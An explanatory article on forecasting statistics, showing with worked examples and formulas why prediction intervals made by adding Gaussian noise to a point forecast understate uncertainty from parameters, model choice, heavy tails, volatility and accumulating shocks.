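# Why adding Gaussian noise to a point forecast understates forecast uncertainty

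## What does adding noise to a forecast do, and what should an interval promise?

A point forecast is a single number that predicts a future value, such as next month's sales or the average temperature next June. It does not show how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. A predictive distribution is the full probability distribution of the future value, given everything the forecaster knows at the time. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, ranks the three in that order, from least to most sophisticated. The extra detail matters for decisions. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes a sales manager who asks for one target figure but still has to decide how much stock to make, when too much ties up money and too little loses sales.

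Many forecasting methods produce only a single number. A common way to turn that number into an interval is to add random draws from a Gaussian distribution (the normal, bell-shaped curve) to it and read off percentiles. This noise-only interval is easy to make but usually too narrow, because its width reflects only the noise the forecaster added.

### What a 95% interval should deliver

The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes the forecast, and the horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. An interval's nominal level is the probability attached to it. Coverage is the share of future values that fall inside their intervals. Measuring it takes many forecasts, because a single miss is little evidence against a 95% interval. Undercoverage means coverage below the nominal level. Calibration is more general and means that stated probabilities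 match observed frequencies. For example, half of all outcomes should fall inside their 50% intervals, and events with a stated chance of 10% should happen about one time in ten.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. A range built from a century of July temperatures may contain tomorrow's temperature exactly as often as it should and still be no help in planning tomorrow. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning a narrow predictive distribution, but sharpness is good only if the distribution is calibrated. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, points out that strong modelling assumptions easily yield narrow intervals, and asks "what use are they if they consistently miss the truth?" Noise-only intervals tend to be narrow for the same reason, and so to miss the outcome too often.

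People often confuse prediction intervals with confidence intervals. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true mean of a process, while a prediction interval is for a future value, which, as Chatfield notes, is a random variable at the time of the forecast. For 100 independent measurements with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2 either side of 50, but the 95% prediction interval for the next measurement extends nearly 20. More data would barely narrow the prediction interval, because individual measurements would still vary. In Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a confidence interval covers only the error in the estimated parameters, and the usual time-series interval covers only random individual errors. An ideal prediction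 interval would cover both, plus three other sources of error.

An interval's stated probability applies to one value at one horizon. A firm that puts a separate 95% interval around its forecast for each of the next twelve months should not expect all twelve to contain the actual values. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 46%.

### The procedure, and why more draws do not help

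The noise-adding procedure runs as follows.

1. Take one point forecast, f.
2. Choose a standard deviation, s. Usually it is the standard deviation of the residuals, the gaps between the model's fitted values and the observations used to fit it.
3. Draw several thousand values from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.
4. Add each draw to f.
5. Sort the sums and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

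Every sum is itself a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean f and standard deviation s. As the number of draws grows, the percentiles therefore settle at

$$f \pm 1.96\,s,$$

a formula that the forecaster could have written down without any simulation. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos work through an example in their textbook section *Prediction intervals*. The last value of a Dow Jones series is 3830, and the naïve method, which forecasts that the next value will equal the last one, gives 3830 again. The residuals have a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval is 3830 ± 1.96 × 22, or 3787 to 3873.

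Simulation gives the same interval endpoints, with a small sampling error. For B draws, the standard error of each endpoint is about 2.67s/√B. In the Dow Jones case, that is 1.9 index points with a thousand draws, 0.6 with ten thousand and 0.06 with a million. A million draws locate the upper endpoint precisely, at 3873.1, but they add no information about the index because they were all generated from two numbers, 3830 and 22.

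### Three kinds of added noise

Forecasters use at least three versions of the procedure, and the differences matter as soon as the horizon exceeds one period.

The crudest version adds the same noise at every horizon, so the interval for ten periods ahead is as wide as the interval for one. This is right if the series consists of a known trend or seasonal pattern plus independent noise, because the forecast error then has the same variance at every horizon. Hitchcock's *Forecasting and Time Series* uses such a model for temperatures in Dubuque. The forecast for June 1976 is 68.3 degrees and the noise has an estimated standard deviation of 3.7, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61 to 76. Under the same assumptions, the interval for a later June would be equally wide.

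Another version multiplies the noise by the square root of h. This suits a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent step. Chatfield warns that the rule holds for no other model and can be seriously wrong elsewhere, in either direction. Exponential smoothing, for instance, forecasts with a weighted average of the latest observation and the latest forecast. Under the model for which that method is optimal, the error variance at horizon h is

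$$[1+(h-1)\alpha^2]\,s^2,$$

where α is the weight on the latest observation and s is the standard deviation of the one-step error. With α = 0.3 and h = 10, the standard deviation comes to 1.35s. The square-root rule would give 3.16s. A noise-only interval can thus be too wide for the shocks while still leaving out every other kind of error.

The most careful version feeds the noise back through the model. It adds a random error to the one-step forecast, treats the sum as the next observation, forecasts one step further, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. Running the process thousands of times gives thousands of possible paths, and percentiles across those paths give the endpoints of the interval at each step. The errors may be Gaussian or may be residuals picked at random, which is called bootstrapping. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, from Victoria's Economic Bulletin,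 applies this to a model of two series and draws the two residuals from the same date together to preserve the correlation between the series.

In the Dow Jones example, the choice affects the 95% intervals but leaves the forecast at 3830. The path column uses resampled residuals.

| Periods ahead | Same noise throughout | Noise times √h | Simulated paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3787 to 3873 | 3787 to 3873 | 3781 to 3871 |
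| 5 | 3787 to 3873 | 3734 to 3926 | 3727 to 3922 |
| 10 | 3787 to 3873 | 3694 to 3966 | 3687 to 3961 |

The square-root rule and the simulated paths nearly agree here because the naïve method treats the index as a random walk. If the index is a random walk with steps of that size, the fixed interval would contain only about 46% of outcomes ten periods ahead.

Simulated paths usually leave out uncertainty about the model's coefficients, though many users take them for a full account of the future. The tsbootstrap software guide's *Forward forecast intervals* describes the standard method, which fits an autoregressive model (one that predicts each value from earlier ones) once and then runs it forward many times with fresh errors, so every path uses the same estimated equation. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) called treating estimates as the true values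 the "plug-in" method, and expected it to produce intervals that are too narrow. Before simulating each path, their alternative draws an error variance from a distribution of plausible values, then draws the model's other parameters from a Gaussian distribution around their estimates, so the paths differ in their equations as well as their errors.

### What a predictive distribution averages over

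Drawing the parameters first is a step towards the full predictive distribution. Write Y for the future value, D for the data, M for the structure of the model (a straight or a curved trend, say) and θ for its parameters. Draper gives the general form:

$$p(Y\mid D)=\iint p(Y\mid \theta,M,D)\;p(\theta,M\mid D)\;d\theta\,dM.$$

In words, the forecast distribution is the average of the distributions of Y under each combination of structure and parameters, weighted by how probable each combination is given the data. If the model needs uncertain inputs, such as next year's growth rate, the average runs over those too. Choosing one best structure and proceeding as if it were correct is a special case that puts all the weight on a single M. Draper objects that this ignores uncertainty about structure, though it can still allow for uncertainty about θ. The noise-only interval is more extreme, since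 it puts all the weight on one structure, one set of parameter values and one set of inputs.

The law of total variance shows how much width this can cost. In its simplest form, with only the parameters unknown,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid D)=\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\theta,D)\mid D\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid\theta,D]\mid D\big)}_{\text{parameters}}.$$

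The noise term is the scatter that would remain if the true parameters were known, averaged over the values they might take. The parameter term measures how much the forecast varies as the parameters range over those values. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses the common names for these terms, aleatoric uncertainty (due to randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (due to limited knowledge).

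A case that has an exact answer appears in Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*. The data are n independent Gaussian observations with known variance σ² and unknown mean μ, and before seeing them the forecaster's beliefs about μ have variance τ². The variance of the next observation is then

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}.$$

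The fraction is the variance added by not knowing μ. When the prior is very vague, it approaches σ²/n, so with 20 observations it adds 5% to the variance and about 2.5% to the width of the interval. Leaving it out hardly matters in a problem this simple.

Applying the law repeatedly brings in the model and its inputs, X. With every expectation and variance taken given the data,

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Var}(Y)={}&\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X,M,\theta)]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X,M,\theta]\mid X,M)]}_{\text{parameters}}\\&+\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X,M]\mid X)]}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])}_{\text{inputs}}.\end{aligned}$$

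The model term measures how much plausible models disagree when given the same inputs, and the input term measures how much the forecast changes as the inputs vary. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) applies a three-part version, with scenarios for the inputs, to Draper's oil price forecasts. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that taking the unknowns in a different order can change the sizes of the parameter, model and input terms. The noise term and the total stay the same in any order.

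The noise-only procedure uses a single f, so the forecast is the same in every draw. The parameter, model and input terms are therefore all zero, leaving only s², which is used in place of the noise term. Similarly, in medical statistics, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) divides up the uncertainty in a measure of a model's performance and notes that the part due to the model is "zero by construction" when researchers release a single fitted model.

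In an invented example, two models fit the past equally well, but one forecasts 100 and the other 120. The noise around either forecast has a standard deviation of 5. If the models are equally likely to be right, noise contributes 25 to the forecast variance and uncertainty about the model contributes 100, for a total of 125, or a standard deviation of 11.2. A forecaster who uses only the first model and adds noise to its forecast will report a 95% interval of about 90 to 110, but its true coverage is 49%.

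All this assumes that s measures only noise, as a residual standard deviation is meant to. A forecaster who instead estimates s from the errors of past forecasts at the same horizon includes some of the missing terms, because those errors came from every source of uncertainty. The understatement therefore comes more from how s is estimated than from the use of Gaussian draws.

### The sources of error that forecasters name

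In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014), Hyndman lists at least four sources of forecast uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the past data, and whether the process that generated the data will continue unchanged. Time-series intervals generally account only for random error, and Hyndman says this is why nominal 95% intervals from one family of models covered only 71% to 87% of outcomes. He writes that simulation could account for the parameters and the choice of model, but that almost nobody used it in 2014 because it took too long.

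Chatfield gives five reasons why intervals come out too narrow:

- The errors may not be Gaussian. They may be lopsided or contain more extreme values than the normal curve allows, and mistakes in the data may contaminate them.
- The forecast may depend on other variables that also need forecasting.
- The analyst may have identified the wrong model.
- Even in the right model, the analyst has to estimate the parameters.
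- The underlying model may change, either during the period of the data or afterwards.

The lists overlap on parameters, choice of model and future change. Chatfield adds the inputs and the shape of the errors. Unlike the other sources, shape affects the noise term itself, because a Gaussian s can be right on average and still put the 2.5th percentile in the wrong place. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) broadens inputs to include imprecise measurements in the data used to fit the model. Future change is the hardest source to fit into the variance formula. It counts towards the total only if the forecaster has included models in which the process changes, so the formula has no term for a break that nobody thought of.

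The noise-only interval is therefore correct when the forecaster knows the right model, its parameters and its inputs, and adds errors that have the true size and shape at the horizon in question. Some forecasts come close to meeting these conditions. The naïve method has no coefficients to estimate, so f ± 1.96s leaves out very little one step ahead in a stable series, if s is well measured and the errors are close to Gaussian. Chatfield defends the formula for everyday use, with the error variance worked out for each horizon. He argues that parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is usually minor beyond about 50 observations, and that the alternatives take much more work for a gain that may not justify it. But he would use 90% or 80% intervals instead of 95%, because the normal curve is least reliable in the tails, and would tell the user explicitly that the calculation assumes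 the future will be like the past.

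## Why is the noise too small even one step ahead?

Forecasters usually estimate s in the interval f ± 1.96s from the model's residuals. But s should be the typical size of an out-of-sample forecast error, the gap between a forecast and an outcome that wasn't used to fit the model, and that error is usually larger. Lee and Scholtes (2013) point out in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* that it includes errors in the parameters and in the form of the model as well as noise. A wrong model may also forecast too high or too low on average. This bias doesn't show up in the residuals of a regression with an intercept, because they always average zero.

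### How fitting shrinks the residuals

Linear regression shows how large the gap can be even when the model is right. Suppose there are n observations, p coefficients (including the intercept) and noise with variance σ². Least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared residuals as small as possible, so the fitted line bends slightly towards the noise in these particular observations. That makes the residuals smaller than the noise. It also makes forecasts of new observations worse, because their noise is different. On average,

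$$\text{residual variance}\approx\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right),\qquad \text{new-data error variance}\approx\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\right).$$

If ε is the noise in the data and H is the matrix that turns observations into fitted values, the residuals are (I − H)ε. For new observations at the same predictor values, with fresh noise ε′, the forecast errors are ε′ − Hε. Because H is a projection whose diagonal entries sum to p, the expected sums of squares are (n − p)σ² for the residuals and (n + p)σ² for the forecast errors. Dividing each by n gives (1 − p/n)σ² and (1 + p/n)σ².

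With 50 observations and 10 coefficients, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.8 = 1.75σ either side of the forecast. The new errors have a standard deviation of √1.2 = 1.10σ. The interval therefore reaches only 1.60 standard deviations each way, and a Gaussian error stays inside it about 89% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of coefficients gives:

| Coefficients (n = 50) | Residual variance | New-data error variance | Coverage, dividing by n | Coverage, dividing by n − p |
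|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96σ² | 1.04σ² | 94% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.80σ² | 1.20σ² | 89% | 93% |
| 25 | 0.50σ² | 1.50σ² | 74% | 89% |

Chatfield's rule of thumb, that parameter uncertainty is usually minor beyond about 50 observations, works for the model with two coefficients but fails badly for the one with 25, because the ratio p/n matters more than n. The table also slightly understates the problem for large models, since it assumes that new observations have the same predictor values as the old ones. If the predictors are Gaussian and take new values, the error variance with 25 coefficients is about 2σ² and coverage falls to roughly two-thirds.

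In the last column, the forecaster divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n, as most regression software does. This makes s² equal σ² on average, but it does not add the error in the estimated coefficients. Parrella and Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference for Hybrid Models on Realized Volatility Forecasting*, make the same objection to intervals that use percentiles of regression residuals. Such intervals set the estimation error to zero, although it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

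The full regression formula, which Statnett (2026), Norway's grid operator, sets out in a comparison of interval methods, does include the coefficient error:

$$\hat y_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+x_0^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_0}.$$

X holds the predictor values in the data, x₀ holds those for the new case, and t is a percentile of Student's t distribution. We use t instead of 1.96 because s is an estimate. The second term under the root averages p/n over the data and is larger for cases with unusual predictor values. With 50 observations and 25 coefficients, a typical interval from this formula is 1.8 times as wide as one computed from uncorrected residuals. The formula's intervals have exactly the right coverage if the relationship is linear and the errors are independent and Gaussian with constant variance.

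### Choosing the model that fits best

Dividing by n − p corrects only for the coefficients in the final model, not for the models that the analyst tried and rejected. Suppose ten models forecast equally well, and each has a residual standard deviation estimated from 50 observations, with a standard error of about 10%. If the ten estimates were independent, the smallest would be about 15% too low on average, and a 95% interval based on it would cover about 90% of outcomes. Models fitted to the same series tend to make similar errors, which reduces this bias, but an automatic search may compare far more than ten models. A model chosen for its fit therefore appears to fit better than it does. Chatfield notes that Picard and Cook named this the optimism principle.

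An early demonstration used neural networks, which can have many coefficients (called weights). In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield (1998) took a well-known series of monthly international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, fitted small networks to the first eleven years, and forecast the last year one month at a time. The best residual standard deviations were around 10,000 passengers, while the test errors typically had a standard deviation of about 20,000.

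| Model | Parameters | Residual s.d. (thousands) | Test error s.d. (thousands) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard seasonal model | 2 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Network | 6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| Network | 11 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| Network | 31 | 9.1 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Network | 61 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 4.6 |

Of these models, the network with 61 weights had the largest test errors but the smallest residual standard deviation, even though Faraway and Chatfield divided by n − p. It also had the best score on Akaike's information criterion, a common measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The network with six weights scored best on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises parameters more heavily. Faraway and Chatfield also plotted the predictions of two other networks. The larger one's extra weights let it fit the middle range of the data more closely, but made its predictions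 for high values too low.

Overfitting can't explain the whole doubling, though. The standard seasonal model has only two parameters and 119 usable observations, so by the regression formulas its ratio should be close to 1, but it is 2.0. Part of the reason is growth in traffic, which averaged about 262,000 passengers a month in the eleven training years and 476,000 in the test year. Errors that grow with traffic would be larger in the test year for any model. Twelve test months are also a small sample. The rise from 2.0 to 4.6 as networks gain weights is better evidence of overfitting than the typical factor of two.

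### Fitting errors and forecast errors across many series

Makridakis and Winkler (1989) compared the two kinds of error directly in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* and found that the differences between their distributions were "quite large and somewhat variable". Because the differences vary, a multiplier that corrects s for one series may be wrong for the next. In a later survey, *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, Makridakis (1995) reports that the correlation between how well a model fits and how well it forecasts was only about 0.2 for the first three horizons. Fit therefore explained about 4% of the variation in forecast accuracy. Makridakis likens choosing models by fit to drawing a polynomial of degree n − 1 through n points, which leaves no residuals but does not make the forecast errors zero.

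*Confidence intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) shows the effect on intervals for the 1,001 series from a forecasting contest called the M-Competition. Over the data used for fitting, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the stated level. Over the forecast period it was much higher, with 17% of outcomes falling outside the 95% intervals just one step ahead. If the errors were Gaussian, that miss rate would mean their standard deviation was about 1.4 times the one used to set the intervals. Makridakis attributes the gap mainly to patterns and relationships that changed after the fitting period. Correcting for the number of coefficients cannot account for these changes.

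Machine-learning forecasters have the same problem. Statnett used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, to forecast short-notice power trades over the cables between Norway and Denmark. To make 80% intervals, its analysts added randomly chosen residuals from the training data to each forecast. These intervals covered 74% of about 5,600 test values. When the analysts instead used errors on data the model had not seen, coverage rose to 79.9% and the average width rose from 146 to 175 megawatts. Neither version used Gaussian noise, so the six-point shortfall came from training residuals that were too small, not from assuming a normal distribution.

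The shortfall can be much larger for a model flexible enough to memorise its training data. *TEFL* (2026), which uses past errors to correct the forecasts of deep neural networks, warns that overfitting makes the training residuals of large networks unreliable. A network that reproduced its training data exactly would have s = 0, so its noise-only interval would have zero width.

One remedy is to calculate every error on data that wasn't used to fit the model. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) does this with cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others. With a time series, ordinary cross-validation lets the model learn from observations that come after the ones it predicts, so forecasters usually collect errors from successive past forecasts instead.

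### Heavy tails

Even with the correct standard deviation, Gaussian noise misrepresents the uncertainty if the forecast errors aren't Gaussian. Financial returns, for example, have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so very large errors are more common. A heavy-tailed error distribution with the same variance as a Gaussian also has more small errors and fewer moderate ones. A Gaussian interval can therefore have about the right coverage at one nominal level but be far off at another.

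If forecast errors follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows their standard deviation exactly, a Gaussian 80% interval covers 84% of outcomes, slightly too many, and a 95% interval covers 94.7%. But a 99% interval covers only 97.9%. Outcomes therefore fall outside it twice as often as they should, and outside a 99.9% interval eight times as often. A forecaster who checked only the 80% and 95% intervals would see little wrong, even though reserves meant to cover a one-in-a-thousand loss would be far too small.

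Drawing from the residuals instead of a Gaussian distribution gives the noise the shape of the observed errors. Parrella and Wu tested this on simulated returns with that same t distribution. They forecast volatility over the next five days with a model that combines a neural network and standard financial models. With 250 days of data, nominal 95% intervals covered 88.4% of outcomes with Gaussian draws and 91.4% with draws from the residuals. They made eight five-day comparisons, using two models, two sample sizes and two kinds of simulated series. Drawing from the residuals raised coverage in all eight, by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. Coverage often remained below 95%, because resampling corrects the shape of the noise but not the error in the fitted model. Resampling also represents the far tails poorly, since a hundred residuals contain about one from the outer 1%, and no draw can be larger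 than the largest residual.

### Skewed errors and logarithms

Chatfield notes that skewed errors are especially common in annual economic quantities that cannot fall below zero and grow steadily. A sales figure of 100, for example, can rise by 150 but can't fall by that much. Percentage change is usually what matters for such quantities, and a model that adds errors to the raw values tends to leave residuals with a long right tail.

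The usual treatment is to fit the model to the logarithms of the data, make a symmetric interval on that scale, and convert its endpoints back. If f is the converted forecast and s the standard deviation of the errors in the logarithms, the 95% interval is

$$f\,e^{-1.96s}\ \text{ to }\ f\,e^{1.96s}.$$

With f = 100 and s = 0.3, the converted interval runs from 56 to 180, or 44 below the forecast and 80 above it. It still has 95% probability, because a value lies between the converted endpoints exactly when its logarithm lies between the original ones. If the errors are Gaussian on the log scale, the converted point forecast of 100 is the median of the future value rather than the mean, which is 104.6. Chatfield says that forecasters rarely correct for this difference.

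A symmetric 95% Gaussian interval with the correct mean and standard deviation would run from 42 to 168. Its total coverage is close to the target, at 95.5%, but 4.3% of outcomes lie above it and only 0.2% below. A firm that planned capacity to the upper limit would run short 4.3% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. At the 99% level, total coverage is also too low, with 1.8% of outcomes outside the interval, nearly all of them above it.

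Taking logarithms also helps when errors grow with the level of a series, as in the airline data. When the standard seasonal model forecast the whole final year from the end of the previous one, its squared errors were 34% larger without logarithms. However, Faraway and Chatfield found that taking logarithms did not improve a comparable network's forecasts, and the method does not work for series with zeros or negative values.

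### Noise that changes size

A single s also fails when the size of the errors varies over time. Financial forecasters often use GARCH models, in which the error variance depends on the previous period's variance and squared error. In one process that Parrella and Wu simulated, each day's variance is 0.00001 plus 73% of the previous day's variance and 10% of the previous day's squared error. The long-run variance is therefore 0.00001/(1 − 0.83), or about 0.000059. If an error of four standard deviations occurs when the variance is at that level, the next day's variance is 2.5 times as large, and a 95% interval with a fixed long-run s would cover only about 79% of Gaussian outcomes. After a long run of very small errors, the same interval would cover nearly 99%. Average coverage could therefore be acceptable even if the interval was too narrow just after a shock, when people are most likely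 to rely on it. Pooling calm and volatile periods also produces heavy-tailed residuals, even if the errors in each period are Gaussian.

*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) accounts for changing volatility by fitting a GARCH model to the residuals and dividing each one by its estimated standard deviation. The interval uses percentiles of these standardised residuals, multiplied by the current estimate of the standard deviation, so it narrows in calm periods and widens in volatile ones.

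Error size may depend on conditions as well as time. In Statnett's data, errors were small when the cables had little spare capacity and large when they had plenty. The interval based on unseen errors had almost exactly the right coverage overall, but its width hardly changed, so it included imports at times when the cable had no room for any. Statnett also tried using only the latest 20 errors, which cover five hours. Conditions often changed within a quarter of an hour, so the width adjusted too late and the nominal 80% intervals covered only 56% of outcomes.

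## How do accumulated shocks and estimated parameters widen the error?

A noise estimate that is right for a one-year forecast can be far too small for a ten-year forecast, because new shocks accumulate after the forecast is made and any mistake in the estimated trend adds to the error every year. A random walk with drift shows both effects in a simple formula.

### A random walk with an estimated drift

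In this model, each year's value equals the previous year's value plus a fixed drift μ and a random shock:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+\varepsilon_t.$$

The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last n yearly changes, μ̂, and forecasts that the series will rise by hμ̂ over the next h years. The forecast error is

$$\underbrace{h(\mu-\hat\mu)}_{\text{drift error}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{t+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{t+h}}_{\text{future shocks}}.$$

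The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to hσ². Positive and negative shocks partly cancel, which is why the standard deviation of their sum grows only with √h. A drift error can't cancel in this way, because it is the same number every year. The average of n independent changes has variance σ²/n, and multiplying the drift error by h multiplies its variance by h². Since the drift error depends only on past shocks, it is independent of the future ones, and the total is

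$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})=\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{n}\right).$$

Future shocks contribute more to the error variance than drift error does when h < n. At h = n each contributes nσ², and at longer horizons drift error contributes more. With n = 25 yearly changes, Gaussian shocks and σ = 1, nominal 95% intervals perform as follows.

| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from drift | Total variance | Coverage, same noise throughout | Coverage, noise times √h |
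|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 58% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40% | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 36 | 26% | 86% |

Most of the shortfall in coverage in the fifth column comes from ignoring the accumulation of shocks. Multiplying the noise by √h corrects for this, but at 20 years outcomes still fall outside the interval nearly three times as often as they should. These figures also depend on the forecaster knowing σ. If the forecaster estimates it from the same 25 changes and still uses 1.96, coverage with the √h rule falls to about 84% at 20 years.

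### Why the square-root rule needs a random walk

The reason for Chatfield's warning about the √h rule is what happens to a shock after it arrives. In a random walk, a shock moves every later value by its full amount. In other linear models, part of it may fade or its effect may grow. If ψⱼ is the effect of a shock j years later, as a multiple of its original size, the error variance with known parameters is

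$$\sigma^2\left(1+\psi_1^2+\psi_2^2+\dots+\psi_{h-1}^2\right).$$

The variance of the h-step forecast error equals hσ² at every horizon only if shocks keep their full size forever. In the model behind exponential smoothing, only a fraction α of each shock persists, so its variance formula contains α².

Shocks fade in a series that returns to its mean. Suppose each year's distance from the mean is 0.8 times the previous year's, plus a new shock (a first-order autoregression). A shock shrinks to 33% of its size after five years and 11% after ten, so the error variance levels off at σ²/(1 − 0.64), or 2.78σ². Adding the same one-step noise at every horizon gives nominal 95% intervals that cover 79% of outcomes at five years and about 76% in the limit. The √h rule instead makes the intervals too wide, by a factor of 2.7 at 20 years.

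For a straight-line trend with independent errors, adding noise of constant variance is correct only if the forecaster knows the line. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that when the forecaster must estimate the parameters, the forecast error variance eventually grows with the square of the horizon for both this model and the random walk. With a line fitted to 25 yearly observations, the error variance is 1.17σ² one year ahead, 1.83σ² at 20 years and 4.0σ² at 50. A nominal 95% interval based on constant noise would cover 93% of outcomes at one year, 85% at 20 years and 67% at 50.

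The √h rule can also understate the error from shocks alone when a rise above the trend in one year makes another more likely in the next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found this pattern in the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk production. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, estimated the drift from five yearly changes, and compared forecasts from past dates with what happened up to 20 years later. The squared errors of the 6,391 forecasts grew with the horizon much as h + h²/n implies, but were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

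Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include 63% of the previous year's shock as well as its own. The lasting effect of a shock is then 1.63 times its initial effect, and over long horizons the error variance is about 1.9 times what independent yearly changes with the same variance would give. They chose 63% to fit the observed forecast errors, so matching the overall size of those errors is not an independent test of the model. Separate estimates for each technology averaged only about 25%. A single value did fit the errors across all 20 horizons, which is stronger evidence for the model.

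Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much these assumptions matter for unlikely outcomes. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 15% (both on the log scale). With those figures, constant noise gives a probability of practically zero that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The √h rule gives 0.3%. Allowing for error in the drift raises the probability to 1.3%, and allowing for correlated shocks as well raises it to 5%, the figure they reported.

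### Totals and averages

Many decisions depend on a total, such as sales over the next year or spending over the next decade. A forecaster might draw noise separately for each year, add the draws to the yearly forecasts and sum the results. This treats the errors as independent, as if a forecast that is too low in year nine were no more likely than usual to be too low in year ten. But for the random walk in the table above, the errors in those two years have a correlation of 0.96 because they share nine shocks and the same drift error.

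In the total of the ten yearly values, the first future shock affects all ten values, the second affects nine, and so on, so the shocks contribute 10² + 9² + … + 1² = 385 to the variance. The drift error enters once in the first year, twice in the second, and so on up to ten times in the tenth. That makes 55 times in all, which adds 55²/25 = 121. The variance of the total is 506, and the standard deviation is 22.5.

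Suppose the forecaster gives every year its correct variance but draws each year's noise independently. The yearly variances then add up to only 70.4, so the simulated total has a standard deviation of 8.4. Each yearly interval still covers 95% of outcomes, but the interval for the total covers 54%. If the independent draws use the one-step variance in every year instead, the interval for the total covers 22%. The interval for the ten-year average has the same coverage as the one for the total, because dividing by ten shrinks the interval and the error equally.

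Independent draws can understate the uncertainty in a total even when the series returns to a mean. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8, the total over a long period has three times the standard deviation that independent draws would give, even if the variance for each year is right. Independent draws can also make the interval too wide. For example, an order that slips from December to January lowers one month's sales and raises the next, so the two errors cancel in the total.

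The remedy is to simulate whole future paths, add up each path and take percentiles of the sums. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* does this for Australian gas production over six months. The sum of the monthly forecasts is 281.8, the mean of 10,000 simulated totals is 281.7, and the 95% interval runs from 254 to 311. Adding up the point forecasts was therefore enough to find the centre of the interval, but finding its width required the simulated paths. But because those paths all come from one fitted model, they include the correlation created by shared shocks and omit any created by a shared parameter error.

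### How to include uncertainty about the parameters

A few models have exact formulas. For the random walk with drift and Gaussian shocks, the interval is

$$y_t+h\hat\mu\;\pm\;t_{n-1}\,s\,\sqrt{h+\frac{h^2}{n}},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average, calculated with n − 1, and the multiplier comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 25 changes, the 95% multiplier is 2.06 instead of 1.96. Software doesn't always use this formula. Hyndman's example on R-bloggers fits this model with two functions from the same R package, and only one of them allows for uncertainty in the drift. With 50 observations and a forecast 40 periods ahead, allowing for it makes the interval about 35% wider.

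When no formula exists, a forecaster can refit the model to artificial data:

1. Fit the model and save its residuals.
2. Generate an artificial history from the fitted model, using residuals drawn at random as the shocks.
3. Estimate the parameters again from the artificial history.
4. Start from the real latest observations and simulate a future path with the new parameters and newly drawn residuals.
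5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times and take percentiles at each horizon.

In the example with 25 changes, the drift estimates from the artificial histories would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Over 20 years, that grows to 4, which gives the variance of 16 in the table. A bootstrap that skips steps 2 and 3 resamples the shocks but omits this variance.

Refitting has weaknesses too, because it creates the artificial histories as if the fitted model were the true one, and it uses residuals that are too small unless the forecaster rescales them. Chatfield cites work by Meade and Islam on growth curves, in which the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow", and adds that people who use the method tend not to publish its failures.

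A Bayesian forecaster instead starts with a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the parameters before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. To simulate each path, the forecaster draws the parameters from the posterior and then adds shocks. For the random walk with drift, the standard flat prior gives exactly the t interval above. More complicated models usually need simulation.

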